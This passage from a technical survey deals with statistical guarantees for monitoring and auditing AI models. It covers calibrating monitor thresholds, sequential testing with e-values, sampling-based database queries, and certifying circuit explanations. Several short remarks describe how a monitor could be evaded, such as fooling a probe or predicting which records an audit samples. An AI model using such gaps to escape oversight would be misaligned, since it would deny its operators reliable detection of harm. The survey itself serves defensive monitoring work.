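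Hoeffding's formula always allows for a variance of 1/4, whereas a harm that occurs in one run in 10,000 has a variance of about 1/10,000. The formula's 184 million cases would be enough to estimate the harm rate to within 0.0001 even if the rate were 50%, which is more than an audit of rare harm needs.

Betting methods avoid most of this waste. Asiaee limits the stake to 1/2, so in the game for a rate of 0.0001, each clean case multiplies the money by at most 1.00005. Reaching $20 takes about 60,000 clean cases, which is twice the minimum but about 1/3,000 of the number Hoeffding's formula requires.

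### The smallest calibration set

The calibration example in the first section used 1,000 safe runs and set the threshold so that ten of them exceeded it. The resulting false alarm rate averages about 1%, but it depends on which runs were in the calibration set. In 58% of such calibrations, the true rate is above 1%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this problem in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 data sets and a 5% limit. When they chose each threshold to give 5% on its own data set, about half of the thresholds gave a rate above the limit on new data.

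To be confident of staying within a limit α, operators need a stricter threshold. The strictest one that n safe runs can supply is the highest score among them. It is too low only if the calibration set contains none of the top-scoring fraction α of all safe runs. The chance of that is (1 − α)ⁿ, so keeping it to at most δ requires

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

This is the rule of three again, with unusually high-scoring safe runs in place of harmful ones. For α = δ = 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the operators need 59 safe runs.

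| False alarm limit per run | Safe runs needed for 95% confidence | Safe runs needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

With fewer runs than this, Sadhuka and colleagues' method sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor raises no false alarms but also catches nothing. They also point out that the overall false alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets, is at most α + δ. An operator who wants at most 5% overall could set α to 4% and δ to 1%, which requires 113 safe runs.

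Calibrating on only the minimum number of runs usually means missing many unsafe ones. With 299 runs and a 1% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the false alarm rate averages only 0.33%. With 1,000 runs, four may exceed the threshold, and the average rises to 0.5%. With 10,000 runs, 83 may exceed it, and the average is 0.84%. A larger calibration set therefore lets operators lower the threshold and catch more unsafe runs under the same limit. How many more depends on how well the scores separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

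Operators can't calibrate on the runs used to train the probe, because its scores on those runs may be unusually good. Tong and colleagues keep half of their safe cases to set the threshold. For an early all-clear with a 1% limit on misses, the 299 calibration runs must be unsafe.

The formula assumes that calibration runs and future runs are independent draws from the same population. Gao warns that the guarantee doesn't extend to each type of task separately or to a series of recalibrations. One of Gao's agent experiments had too few safe cases to set any threshold.

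### Steps of one run are not separate cases

Twenty safe runs of 50 steps each provide 1,000 scores but only 20 calibration cases, because the false alarm limit applies to whole runs and each run contributes only its highest score. The steps in a run also share a task, a user and a codebase, so scoring more of them doesn't measure how the probe behaves on other tasks.

When estimating averages from grouped cases, survey statisticians roughly correct for correlation by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. For runs of 50 steps and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so 1,000 steps count as about 170 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 39. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation, and that the adjusted number shouldn't be used in an exact formula like the one for a clean sample.

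*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how much a confidence bound depends on what counts as one case. It tested an evaluation procedure for false positives and found none in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Counting each component separately in every test condition gives 54 cases without a false positive and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper bases its safety verdict on the 20 components.

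Published safety results don't always make clear which unit is being counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which found harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and about half of the responses to one of the four were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce harmful responses, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users experience. Similarly, a tester who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has carried out only one trial.

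### Watching thousands of features at once

A monitor might track 10,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per run, a safe run will produce 100 false alarms on average. The usual remedy is to divide a total 1% chance of a false alarm equally among the features, so that each is allowed one in a million. Valentin (2026) explains in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* that this works however the tests depend on one another, but loses statistical power when they are correlated. If all 10,000 features always fired together, they would amount to one test and need no correction.

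With exact e-processes, the split raises the alarm threshold for each feature from 100 to 1,000,000. Since the wait grows with the logarithm of the threshold, a feature as informative as the probe in the earlier example would take about 46 steps to reach it, compared with 15 for a single probe. That delay is tolerable in a long run but takes up nearly all of a 50-step run. Operators who already suspect 100 particular features could reserve half the budget for them, which lowers the threshold for each to 20,000 and the wait to about 33 steps.

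The split harms calibration far more. Certifying a separate threshold for each feature at a limit of one in a million takes at least three million safe runs. But the guarantee of Sadhuka and colleagues holds for any way of computing a score, so the operators can put all the features on a common scale and use the highest value in each run as its score. They then have only one threshold to calibrate, and 299 safe runs are again enough for a 1% limit. However, a few features with erratic scores can raise the threshold for all the others.

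In *The Cost of Adaptivity*, Shihab and Habib (2026) calculated how much wider confidence intervals for averages must be when an analyst can check any of M independent signals at any time up to T. The squared width has to grow in proportion to log M + log log T, and they proved that no intervals centred on the sample averages can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With their construction, 95% intervals for 10,000 signals over a million observations are about 43% wider than for one signal, so the same precision takes about twice as much data. Ordinary intervals, which don't correct for this freedom to choose, contained the true value only 30% of the time when an analyst picked the worst-looking moment for one signal, and never when there were ten signals to choose from.

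Averaging is often better than splitting the budget. Like the gamblers' pooled money in the earlier example, the average of the features' e-values is still an e-value, even if the features depend on one another. If one feature has an e-value of 1,000,000 and the other 9,999 have zero, the average is 100, exactly enough for an alarm at 1%. The average also reaches 100 if 1,000 features have e-values of 1,000, though none of them would reach the split threshold. *E-values* (2019) proves that any valid method that improves on the average in some cases must do worse in others, provided it treats all the e-values alike and gives zero when they are all zero.

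A high average is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the features responsible. Asiaee suggests identifying them with a procedure that Wang and Ramdas published in 2022. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flagged features that are actually normal. For K features and a limit of α, it flags the k features with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all of those e-values are at least K/(αk). With 10,000 features and a 10% limit, a lone feature needs an e-value of 100,000 to be flagged, but 50 features flagged together need only 2,000 each.

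The guarantee follows because a normal feature with e-value E is flagged only if E is at least K/(αk), where K is the number of features and k is the number flagged. Its share of the flags, 1/k, is therefore at most αE/K. Since E averages at most one, each normal feature adds at most α/K to the expected share of false flags, and together they add at most α. The guarantee holds under early stopping only if each feature's e-process remains fair given the history of all the features, not just its own.

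Limiting false discoveries among features does not limit the share of alarms that are false. In the example of a million runs, a false alarm rate of 1% meant that 99.6% of the alarms were false.

### Looking where harm is likelier

Auditors can find more harm by reviewing suspicious runs more often, but a plain average would then overstate the harm rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each reviewed run's result by the run's chance of selection under uniform sampling, divided by its actual chance. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the harm rate in the original traffic.

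Suppose 100 of a million runs are unsafe, and 80 of those are among the 10,000 with the highest probe scores. A uniform sample of 10,000 runs contains one unsafe run on average. If the auditors instead draw half the sample from the high-scoring runs and half from all runs, they find about 40 unsafe runs. Each high-scoring run gets a weight of about 0.02, and each of the others a weight of 2.

The auditors find 40 times as many unsafe runs, but the variance of their estimate falls by only 58%. Nearly all of what remains comes from the 20 unsafe runs with low scores. The sample usually contains none of them, and one that does turn up counts a hundred times as much as a high-scoring one. The gain therefore depends heavily on how few unsafe runs the probe overlooks:

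| Share of reviews drawn from high-scoring runs | Variance if they include 80 of the 100 unsafe runs (uniform sampling = 1) | Variance if they include 99 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 20 | 1.0 |

If 99% of reviews go to high-scoring runs, and those runs include 80 of the 100 unsafe ones, about 499 audits in 500 will find none of the other 20. These audits will estimate the harm rate at around 80 per million, and their results will look reassuringly consistent. The remaining audit will find one of the 20, give it a weight of 100, and estimate the rate at about 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

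Asiaee limits the weights by drawing a fixed share of runs from the original distribution. If the remaining share s is drawn according to the suspicion scores, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − s). The auditors may change which runs they favour as results come in, provided they set the probabilities before each draw. The width of a Hoeffding-style interval is proportional to the maximum weight, so s = 50% doubles the width and quadruples the data needed for a given precision. Betting intervals avoid this fixed increase because they adapt to the actual variance of the weighted results.

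The rule of three still applies to low-scoring runs under importance sampling. In the half-and-half audit, about 5,000 of the 10,000 reviews cover these runs. Even if all of these reviews are clean, the upper bound on the runs' harm rate is 6 in 10,000. Runs by an attacker who has learned to fool the probe will be in this group, and ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 there still takes about 30,000 clean reviews.

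## Database experiments: answering queries from samples with error bounds

An audit that estimates how often a model misbehaves is a kind of database query that computes an average over a table of logged runs. Database researchers have spent decades answering such queries from samples, which they call approximate query processing, and have measured how much work early stopping saves. Most of their tables contain data on flights, taxi trips or sales, and none contains model activations. Recent experiments come closer to monitoring because reading each row requires a call to a large model.

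### Watching an answer converge

A conventional database reads every relevant row before it returns an average. *Online Aggregation* (Hellerstein, Haas and Wang, 1997) proposed letting users follow a query's progress and control it while it runs. The database reads rows in random order, so the rows read so far are always a random sample of the table. It keeps updating the average and a confidence interval, and the user stops the query when the interval is narrow enough.

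Suppose operators have a log of a million exchanges between users and a language model, and want to know the share in which a certain sparse-autoencoder feature exceeds a threshold. They kept the text but not the activations, so they have to run the model again on every exchange they sample. If the true share is 2%, the usual 95% interval is about ±0.9 percentage points after 1,000 exchanges and ±0.5 after 3,000. If ±0.5 is good enough, they can stop after those 3,000 exchanges, which are 0.3% of the log.

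The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. With few observations, the approximation can be very inaccurate. After 100 exchanges, there is a 13% chance that the feature has never exceeded the threshold. The estimated variance is then zero, and the interval is the single point 0%. A rule that stops sampling once the interval is narrower than ±0.5 points would stop at this point, with an estimate that the feature never fires.

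Statisticians call an interval finite-sample if its guarantee holds at every sample size. The exact binomial interval for a share is finite-sample and needs about 3,800 exchanges to reach ±0.5 percentage points, a quarter more than the approximation. Hoeffding's formula is also finite-sample but needs about 74,000.

A finite-sample interval can still fail under peeking, when someone checks it repeatedly as data comes in. For this reason, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *PilotDB* that the interval on an online-aggregation display is not a valid error guarantee. Macke, Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Approximate Aggregation with Distribution-Sensitive Interval Guarantees*, identify an earlier database system that lost its guarantee by repeatedly recomputing a finite-sample interval as data came in.

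The inventors of online aggregation built prototypes in three database systems, but the technique never caught on commercially. In *Online Aggregation 10-Year Feedback*, Hellerstein, Haas and Wang (2007) blamed customers' aversion to statistics and the difficulty of justifying changes to a commercial database engine. Zhu and colleagues still describe industrial use of approximate queries as limited.

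### Stored samples

Online aggregation reports the precision it has reached so far. A user who needs an error below 5% may discover only after a long wait that the query has to read the whole table. Other systems let the user specify an error limit in advance and then calculate how much data to read.

*BlinkDB*, by Agarwal, Mozafari and colleagues, answers queries from samples drawn before any query arrives. A user can request an average to within 10% at 95% confidence, or the best answer available in five seconds. The system runs the query on small samples, predicts how error and running time will change with sample size, and uses those predictions to choose a stored sample. On 100 machines, it answered queries over as much as 17 terabytes in under two seconds, with errors of 2–10%. This was over 200 times as fast as Hive, a standard system that read all the data.

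Stored samples are particularly useful for small groups. A video company's log might contain 100 million sessions from New York and fewer than 4,000 from Galena, Illinois. A uniform sample large enough for New York would contain almost no sessions from Galena. BlinkDB therefore stores stratified samples, which limit the number of rows from each large group and keep a larger share of the rows from small ones. Monitor operators could do the same for rare types of task.

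Anyone storing samples would have to know in advance which groups will matter. BlinkDB assumes that future queries will filter and group by the same sets of columns as past ones. Agarwal and colleagues checked this on queries from two companies. Only 182 sets of columns covered all 18,096 queries from the video company Conviva, and 455 covered all 69,438 from Facebook. Safety investigators' queries are less predictable, since a new kind of attack may lead them to ask about something that nobody recorded. Stored samples also need refreshing when the data change.

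### Stopping at any time with a finite-sample guarantee

Macke and colleagues built a system that shuffles a table once and then reads it until the answer to a query is clear. To find which airports' flights leave early on average, it can stop once every airport's confidence interval for average delay lies entirely above or below zero. If only a few airports remain undecided, it skips blocks of data that contain no flights from them.

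To allow repeated checks, the system divides the error budget as Asiaee does, but it checks after large batches instead of after every observation. Over a million scores with a total error probability of 5%, the last of 25 equally spaced checks gets an error probability of about 0.00005. If the system checked after every score, the last check would get about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. With Hoeffding's formula, checking in batches therefore makes the final interval 42% narrower.

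They also addressed the problem that Hoeffding's interval depends on the full range of a column. One flight delayed by a day widens the interval for every airport, including those where no flight was ever more than an hour late. An interval derived from Bernstein's inequality does better. Ignoring constants, its half-width is

σ/√m + (b − a)/m,

where σ is the standard deviation in the sample, m is the number of rows read, and a and b are the lowest and highest values the column can contain. The range still matters, but its contribution falls with m instead of √m.

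Macke and colleagues reduce this contribution further by "range trimming". To find a lower bound on the average, they set aside the largest value in the sample and treat the rest as a random sample of all the table's rows with smaller values. Leaving out the highest values can't raise an average, so a lower bound on the average of those rows also holds for the whole table. This bound depends on the largest value in the sample rather than the largest possible value. The upper bound works the same way, with the smallest value set aside.

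They tested this on 606 million flight records, made by copying a public data set five times:

| Question | Reading everything | Early stopping, Hoeffding | Early stopping, Bernstein with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay at O'Hare, to within 50% | 21.4 s | 0.35 s | 0.01 s |
| Is O'Hare's average delay above 10 minutes? | 21.0 s | 1.57 s | 0.02 s |
| Which airline has the highest average delay? | 46.7 s | 40.3 s | 0.30 s |
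| One airline's weekdays, ranked by delay | 29.6 s | 29.9 s | 11.8 s |
| Which airports have a negative average delay? | 49.2 s | 102.4 s | 13.1 s |

Early stopping helps most with easy queries, such as estimating an average with a tolerance of 50%. Queries take longer when an average is close to the threshold or when some groups have few rows. With Hoeffding's interval, the airport query still read the entire table, and computing intervals along the way doubled its running time.

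Every answer was correct or within its tolerance, but this is a weak test of the guarantee. Macke and colleagues set the allowed error probability to 10⁻¹⁵, so they would almost certainly have found no errors even if the true probability had been a billion times that. The proof is better evidence, though it assumes that the rows are in random order and that each column's range is known.

Range trimming would help operators who want to show that a feature's average activation is at least some value, since a few enormous activations elsewhere would no longer loosen the bound. It would not tighten an upper bound on the rate of a rare harm. If each run counts as 0 or 1 and every sampled run is a 0, the smallest value seen is already the lowest possible. The upper bound must still allow for unseen 1s, so the rule of three applies as before.

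### Promising an error before the query runs

PilotDB needs no stored samples. It first runs the query on a small pilot sample, typically 0.05% of the largest table, and uses the result to decide how much data the final query must read. The user specifies a relative error e and a confidence level, such as 5% and 95%. From the pilot, PilotDB computes a lower bound L on the answer and an upper bound U on the variance that the final estimate would have at a given sample size. It then looks for a sample size at which

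z√U / L ≤ e,

where z is the multiplier for a normal interval. Each of the two bounds may be wrong with a small probability, so PilotDB raises the confidence level of the final interval to compensate. With the default settings, a 95% guarantee uses a 98.3% interval and allows each bound a 1.7% chance of error.

Suppose operators want to estimate the 2% share in the earlier log to within a tenth of its value, or ±0.2 percentage points. A pilot of 500 exchanges would include about ten with the feature. With so few, the lower bound on the share is only about 0.7%, so the formula requires sampling over a fifth of the log. PilotDB rejects any plan that samples more than 10% of a table and would run the exact query instead. A pilot of 5,000 exchanges would include about 100 with the feature and reduce the final sample to roughly 45,000. If the operators had known the share in advance, about 19,000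 would have been enough. Guaranteeing the error before the query runs therefore more than doubles the sample here. The 10% limit reflects how much work sampling takes in a database, so operators who spend most of their computing time rerunning a model might well accept a larger sample.

Zhu and colleagues ran each test query 20 times at several error targets, and the actual error was always below the target. The largest errors were about half the target, so their system was reading more data than it needed to. With a 5% error target, it was up to 126 times as fast as the exact query on PostgreSQL and SQL Server, and up to 13 times as fast on DuckDB, which is already fast at such queries. In the worst case it was 8% slower. On a separate set of skewed data, simple averages and totals ran 125 times as fast on average, but queries that split the data into groups ran only 1.4 times as fast.

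PilotDB's guarantee is approximate because both the pilot's bounds and the final interval rely on large samples. PilotDB avoids peeking by fixing the final sample size after the pilot and checking once. This could suit a scheduled audit, where nobody needs the answer early.

Much of the speed comes from reading whole blocks of neighbouring rows instead of scattered single rows. Rows in a block are often alike, as are steps in one agent's run, so PilotDB treats the block as the unit of sampling. When Zhu and colleagues replaced their analysis with a standard one, errors reached 52 times the target. In a query that combined two tables sampled by block, an interval meant to contain the true answer 95% of the time did so as little as 8% of the time.

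### Stopping when the verdict is settled

Monitoring often requires only a verdict, not a precise number. *Biathlon* (Chang, Lo and Ye, 2024) applies this idea to prediction services that feed a small model averages computed over large tables. A service that predicts taxi fares, for example, may have to summarise many past trips to make one prediction. Computing these inputs takes far longer than running the model.

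Biathlon starts by estimating each input from 5% of the relevant records. It then generates 1,000 plausible sets of inputs, given the sampling error, and runs the model on all of them. If at least 95% of the runs give the same class as the current estimate, it stops. Otherwise it reads more records, giving priority to the inputs that most affect this prediction, and checks again. The inputs that matter can vary between predictions. In a decision tree, for instance, one input may matter only if another is below 0.8.

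On seven prediction tasks, Biathlon was 5.3 to 16.6 times as fast as computing every input exactly, and accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. It read about 5–14% of the data. The guarantee is approximate because it assumes errors in averages and totals are normally distributed. Biathlon also applies the same 95% condition after every round without correcting for repeated checks. Still, 95–100% of its predictions stayed within the permitted distance of the exact result. It averaged fewer than five rounds, so repeated checks had little opportunity to cause errors. The permitted distance for numerical predictions was also fairly generous, since it equaled the model's own average error.

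Chang and colleagues advise against using Biathlon with deep neural networks, because running one a thousand times would take more computation than the sampling saves. Running a linear probe a thousand times takes little computation. If the probe's inputs were averages of a verifier's scores over a finished transcript, a similar method could stop calling the verifier when further scores were unlikely to change the probe's classification.

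Sampling wouldn't work for a monitor that uses the highest score in a run. Neither Biathlon nor PilotDB estimates maximums from samples, because one unread row can change a maximum completely. If only one token in a transcript reveals an attack, reading a random tenth of the tokens finds it only 10% of the time, and no statistic computed from the other tokens will help.

| System | When the user learns the error | Is the guarantee finite-sample? | Does it survive peeking? |
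|---|---|---|---|
| Hellerstein and colleagues, online aggregation | While the query runs | Depends on the interval used | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues, BlinkDB | Before the query, by request | No | Not designed for continuous checks |
| Macke and colleagues | While the query runs | Yes | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, PilotDB | Before the query, by request | No | Avoids it by checking once |
| Chang and colleagues, Biathlon | While it computes the inputs | No | No |

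### When each row needs a model call

In most of these experiments, reading a row takes a tiny fraction of a second. Monitoring is more like querying text or video, where a model has to judge each row. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) estimates that such a query over Wikipedia would cost $300,000 with a commercial model and $320 million with human annotators, compared with $0.000026 for a conventional query over the same amount of structured data. The model prices date from the time of GPT-4, but the gap is so large that there would still be a strong reason to avoid unnecessary calls even if prices fell sharply.

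Researchers call the resource-intensive judge an oracle and use an easily computed score, called a proxy, to choose which rows it judges. The oracle may be wrong, but its answers count as correct for the query. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ABae, which scores every row with the proxy, sorts the rows into groups by score, and has the oracle judge a random sample from each group. ABae then adds up the groups' estimated totals to estimate the total for the whole table. A bad proxy makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

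Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate from a given number of calls by sampling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. Suppose a small text classifier picks out 100,000 of the million exchanges, and the feature exceeds its threshold in 15% of those. The other 900,000 exchanges contain 5,000 more cases. The standard deviations within the two groups are 0.36 and 0.07, so about 35% of the sample should come from the smaller group. An interval of ±0.5 points then requires about 1,600 exchanges instead of 3,000.

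The standard deviations are unknown and have to be estimated from a pilot sample. If the pilot finds no cases in the low-scoring group, that group's estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns it no further samples. Every group therefore needs a minimum number of samples.

Prediction-powered inference instead averages the proxy's predictions over all rows, then corrects this average using the proxy's errors on a random sample that the oracle has labeled. If the proxy predicts that the feature exceeds the threshold in 3% of exchanges, and the sample shows that this is too high by 1.1 percentage points, the corrected estimate is 1.9%. Only the correction has sampling error. If the proxy is wrong on 1% of exchanges, the correction's variance is about half that of a plain estimate of a 2% share, so about half as many oracle calls give the same precision.

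### Finding the rows instead of counting them

Investigators may want a list of the exchanges in which the feature exceeds its threshold. The usual measures of its quality are recall, the share of all matching rows it includes, and precision, the share of listed rows that match. Recall corresponds to a monitor's power.

*PROBE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that use a labelled sample to choose a proxy threshold that meets a quality target. Showing that a threshold meets such a target requires matching rows in the sample, just as bounding a monitor's miss rate requires unsafe runs. Even 90% recall at 95% confidence requires at least 29 matching rows, or about 290,000 oracle calls if one row in 10,000 matches. Zhao and colleagues note that when matches are scarce, these systems may choose very cautious thresholds that send many rows to the oracle, or badly estimated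 ones that miss the target. A target for overall accuracy would not help, because when matches are scarce a system that rejects every row would easily meet it.

One of the test queries looks for images that show a given airline's logo. Only five of the 230,400 airline-image pairs match. A uniform 10% sample would use 23,040 model calls and still have a 59% chance of missing all five.

PROBE instead has the model judge the highest-scoring pairs first, then searches around any matches it finds. It keeps a quarter of each batch for random pairs, because some matches have low scores. If it finds no matches, it sends every row to the model. Across the test queries, it was 4.9 times as fast (geometric mean) as judging every row. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.762, compared with 0.797 when the model judged everything. That is a good trade-off for many searches, but PROBE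 doesn't guarantee a limit on the number of missed matches.

### AI workflows as queries

Developers often generate several answers to each training question, score them with a reward model (a model trained to judge answers), and keep the best. *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (Wang, Xu and Chan, 2026) treats this as a database query that sorts answers by score. A decision tree trained on simple properties, such as length and formatting, selects which answers the reward model needs to score.

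This took up to 19 times fewer reward-model calls than scoring every answer. On mathematics questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 92.95% to 91.16%. A loss of 1.8 points may be acceptable when selecting training data, but in a monitor the equivalent loss would mean missed harm. An attacker can also change the length and formatting of a text.

Wang and colleagues also estimated averages and totals by sampling until the interval became narrow and stable. When they balanced the matching and non-matching rows, 10–15% of the usual oracle calls kept the error below 10%. With the original labels, queries on small tables could still have substantial errors after about 20% of the calls. These errors are a warning for monitoring, where labels are far more unbalanced than in most databases. They describe the interval as a normal approximation for a fixed budget, so the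 stopping rule has no guarantee when the interval is checked repeatedly.

SignalCount, which is already in commercial use, estimates how many records in a filtered set meet a criterion written in plain language, such as patients who stopped a drug because it didn't work. The ordinary system uses a language model as the final judge, and each call takes a median of 3.7 seconds. SignalCount instead scores at most 1,000 random records with a fast classifier, then uses a table built from the judge's past decisions to convert each score into a probability that the judge would accept the record. It doesn't call the judge when a user asks a question.

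In 99% of the timed estimates, the answer arrived within 3.8 seconds. For filtered sets of over 500,000 records, sending every record to the judge would cost about 1,100 times as much. For customers whose data Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues had held out, the nominal 90% interval contained the final count in 92% of cases. This is strong evidence for the average customer and criterion in this deployment, but the result depends on future criteria resembling past ones. The conversion table and the interval's safety margins also need refitting whenever the classifier or the judge changes.

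The estimates were also about 15% too high overall, although the probabilities were nearly unbiased across all records. Errors for different criteria cancelled out in the pooled data but not in the count for any one criterion. A probe calibrated on all traffic could likewise overestimate one kind of misuse and underestimate another.

The classifier also gave low scores to some matches. SignalCount counts any record that scores below 0.10 as a certain rejection, but in the main test data the judge had accepted 0.42% of these records. Because so many records scored below 0.10, those matches made up about 4% of all the records the judge accepted.

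### How much of the activations to keep

Logging activations would let investigators try a new probe without rerunning the model, but the log would be enormous. At two bytes per number, even GPT-2 small produces 18 kilobytes of activations per token. A million runs of 10,000 tokens would take 184 terabytes, compared with roughly 40 gigabytes for the text. A larger model with 60 layers of 8,000 numbers each would need almost 10 petabytes for the same runs.

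Operators can save most of this space if they know what they will ask:

| What the operators keep from a million runs of GPT-2 small | Storage | Questions they can answer without rerunning the model |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 184 TB | Any question about the activations |
| One layer | 15 TB | Any question about that layer |
| All activations for 30,000 random runs | 5.5 TB | Estimates of averages and shares, for any probe |
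| One probe's score for every token | 20 GB | Any question about that probe's scores |
| One probe's highest score in each run | 2 MB | How many runs exceed any threshold, and which ones |

The last row avoids the problem with maximums. A monitor that reads every token while the model runs can record the highest score with almost no extra computation, and later queries can use the exact recorded scores. Sampling is more useful for questions that come up after the runs, because a random sample of complete activations works for a probe that nobody had thought of at the time, though not for very rare harms.

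The alternative is to rerun the model on stored text. This takes little storage but uses computation for every new question, so early stopping saves more. It also requires the operators to keep the exact version of the model that produced the text, since another version would produce different activations.

### A finished log and live traffic

Sampling a log estimates how often something happens. In the example of the million exchanges, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 in which the feature exceeds its threshold and leaves about 19,940 others like them unchecked. Sampling is fine for an audit, but a monitor that has to catch individual cases can't skip 99.7% of the traffic.

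The guarantees also depend on reading the exchanges in random order. Suppose all 20,000 cases happened on the last day of the log. Operators who read the first 3,000 exchanges in order of arrival would find none, and the rule of three would give them an upper bound of 0.1% when the true share is 2%. If they shuffled the log first, they would find about 60. A live monitor cannot shuffle, because it has to take exchanges as they arrive.

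A table is also finite. Macke and colleagues sample it without replacement, which narrows the Hoeffding-style interval by an additional factor of about √(1 − m/N), where m is the number of rows read and N is the number in the table. After half the rows, the interval is 29% narrower than it would be with an unlimited supply of rows, and after all of them the answer is exact. Future traffic can't be estimated with the same certainty, however much data is read.

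Random sampling from a finished log works well against attackers who can't predict or influence which records are drawn. SignalCount derives its sample from a fixed hash of the query, so that repeating a question gives the same answer. Consistent answers are sensible for customers, but an attacker who could predict the hash and choose a record's identifier could keep that record out of the sample. Proxies are easier to attack. In a stratified estimate, fooling the proxy makes the estimate less precise, as long as every group gets some random checks. In a search for individual cases, it can remove all of the attacker's exchanges from the results.

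When sampling doesn't work, a database system can still read all the data. PilotDB runs the exact query and loses only the time it spent on the pilot, and PROBE can send every row to the language model. A monitor that stopped reading an agent's run at step 15 can also read the rest later, but by then the agent may have done something harmful, such as deleting a database.

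## Experiments on repeated measurement: stopping when an estimate is precise enough

Stopping early should work well in a laboratory, where researchers can run a model as often as their budget allows and in random order, and where no agent does damage while they wait for more evidence. Of the experiments in this section, only Asiaee's combine interventions on activations with a stopping rule that has a guarantee. The others repeatedly sample or score language models' answers, and none involves live traffic.

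### What an intervention on activations measures

Asiaee first tested whether a shrunken neural network still works the way the original does. The original recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, and had two hidden layers of 512 units each. Asiaee shrank the second hidden layer in several ways, such as merging units or deleting those whose activations varied least.

Two networks can compute the same answers in different ways, so the test changes the internals of both. It runs an image through one network and replaces some activations in the second hidden layer with those from another image, choosing each remaining unit with a fixed probability. It then makes the matching swaps in the other network and checks whether both predict the same digit. Fidelity is the share of tests in which they agree.

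The result depends heavily on how many activations the test swaps. With a 10% chance of a swap, the 256-unit network that kept the most variable units agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests. With a 50% chance, it agreed in only 68.9%, and no shrunken network came close to 90%. Even a precise estimate at 10% therefore doesn't apply at 50%.

The second set of experiments used activation patching on GPT-2 Small. The model has to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The behaviour score is how strongly the model's output favours the right answer, "Mary", over "John". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Asiaee copied the activations of 3 to 13 heads from the clean run into the corrupted run, which on average recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%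 of the preference for "Mary".

### 102 tests or 1,875

The betting method needed 102 tests to certify with 95% confidence that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the preference, while Asiaee's anytime-valid version of Hoeffding's interval needed 1,875. Each test takes three runs of the model, so the betting method took about 300 runs instead of 5,600.

| Claim | Estimated average | Tests with betting | Tests with Hoeffding |
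|---|---|---|---|
| 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% | 97.2% | 102 | 1,875 |
| 13-head circuit recovers at least 95% | 97.2% | 357 | over 2,000 |
| 7-head circuit recovers at least 95% | 95.9% | 1,545 | over 2,000 |
| 256-unit MNIST network agrees at least 90% of the time | 99.0% | 64 | 1,141 |
| 256-unit MNIST network agrees at least 95% of the time | 99.0% | 252 | 6,888 |
| 128-unit MNIST network agrees at least 90% of the time | 91.7% | 4,725 | over 10,000 |

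Asiaee reports that betting requires 10 to 30 times fewer tests, but the comparison is with a loose anytime-valid bound. The experiments don't include a baseline with the number of tests fixed in advance. For such a baseline, with the result checked only once, Hoeffding's ordinary formula requires about 360 tests for the 13-head circuit and the 90% target, which is 3.5 times as many as betting requires.

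For the 256-unit MNIST network, betting saved no tests compared with fixing the number in advance. Each test has a yes-or-no result, so an exact binomial test can be used. A plan to run 61 tests and accept the 90% claim if the networks disagree at most twice has an error probability below 5%, and it would accept the claim 98% of the time at a fidelity of 99%. Betting took 64 tests, but it let Asiaee check after every test and didn't require guessing the fidelity beforehand.

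Even comparing the original network with itself took 64 tests. Asiaee limits the stake to 1/2, so each agreement multiplies the money by at most 1.05 in the game against a fidelity of 90%. Turning $1 into $20 therefore takes at least 62 agreements, and a few more because the first stake is zero.

Asiaee also examined whether the intervals stay reliable under repeated checking. In each of 500 runs on the MNIST network, the program checked the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a value chosen beforehand. At that point, the 90% betting intervals contained the true disagreement rate in 93.0% of runs, the 95% intervals in 96.6%, and the 99% intervals in 99.2%. Hoeffding's wider intervals contained it in every run at all three levels.

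### Favouring the tests most likely to fail

Asiaee also tried to speed up certification by focusing on swaps that seemed likely to matter. Part of the sampling favoured units with large weights in the next layer, and importance weighting corrected for this. With 30% of the sampling directed this way, certifying the 256-unit network at 90% took more tests, 131 instead of 64. In a separate comparison with 70% directed this way, the median was 255 tests.

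The slowdown comes largely from the weights. With 30% directed sampling, one result can count up to 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much as usual. The betting method requires scores between 0 and 1, so it divides every weighted result by 1.43. This lowers the disagreement rate the gambler is trying to rule out from 10% to 7%, and an agreement now multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1.035. Even if the networks never disagree, reaching $20 takes at least 88 tests instead of 62. Finding more disagreements doesn't help, because certifying high fidelity mostly takes a long series of agreements.

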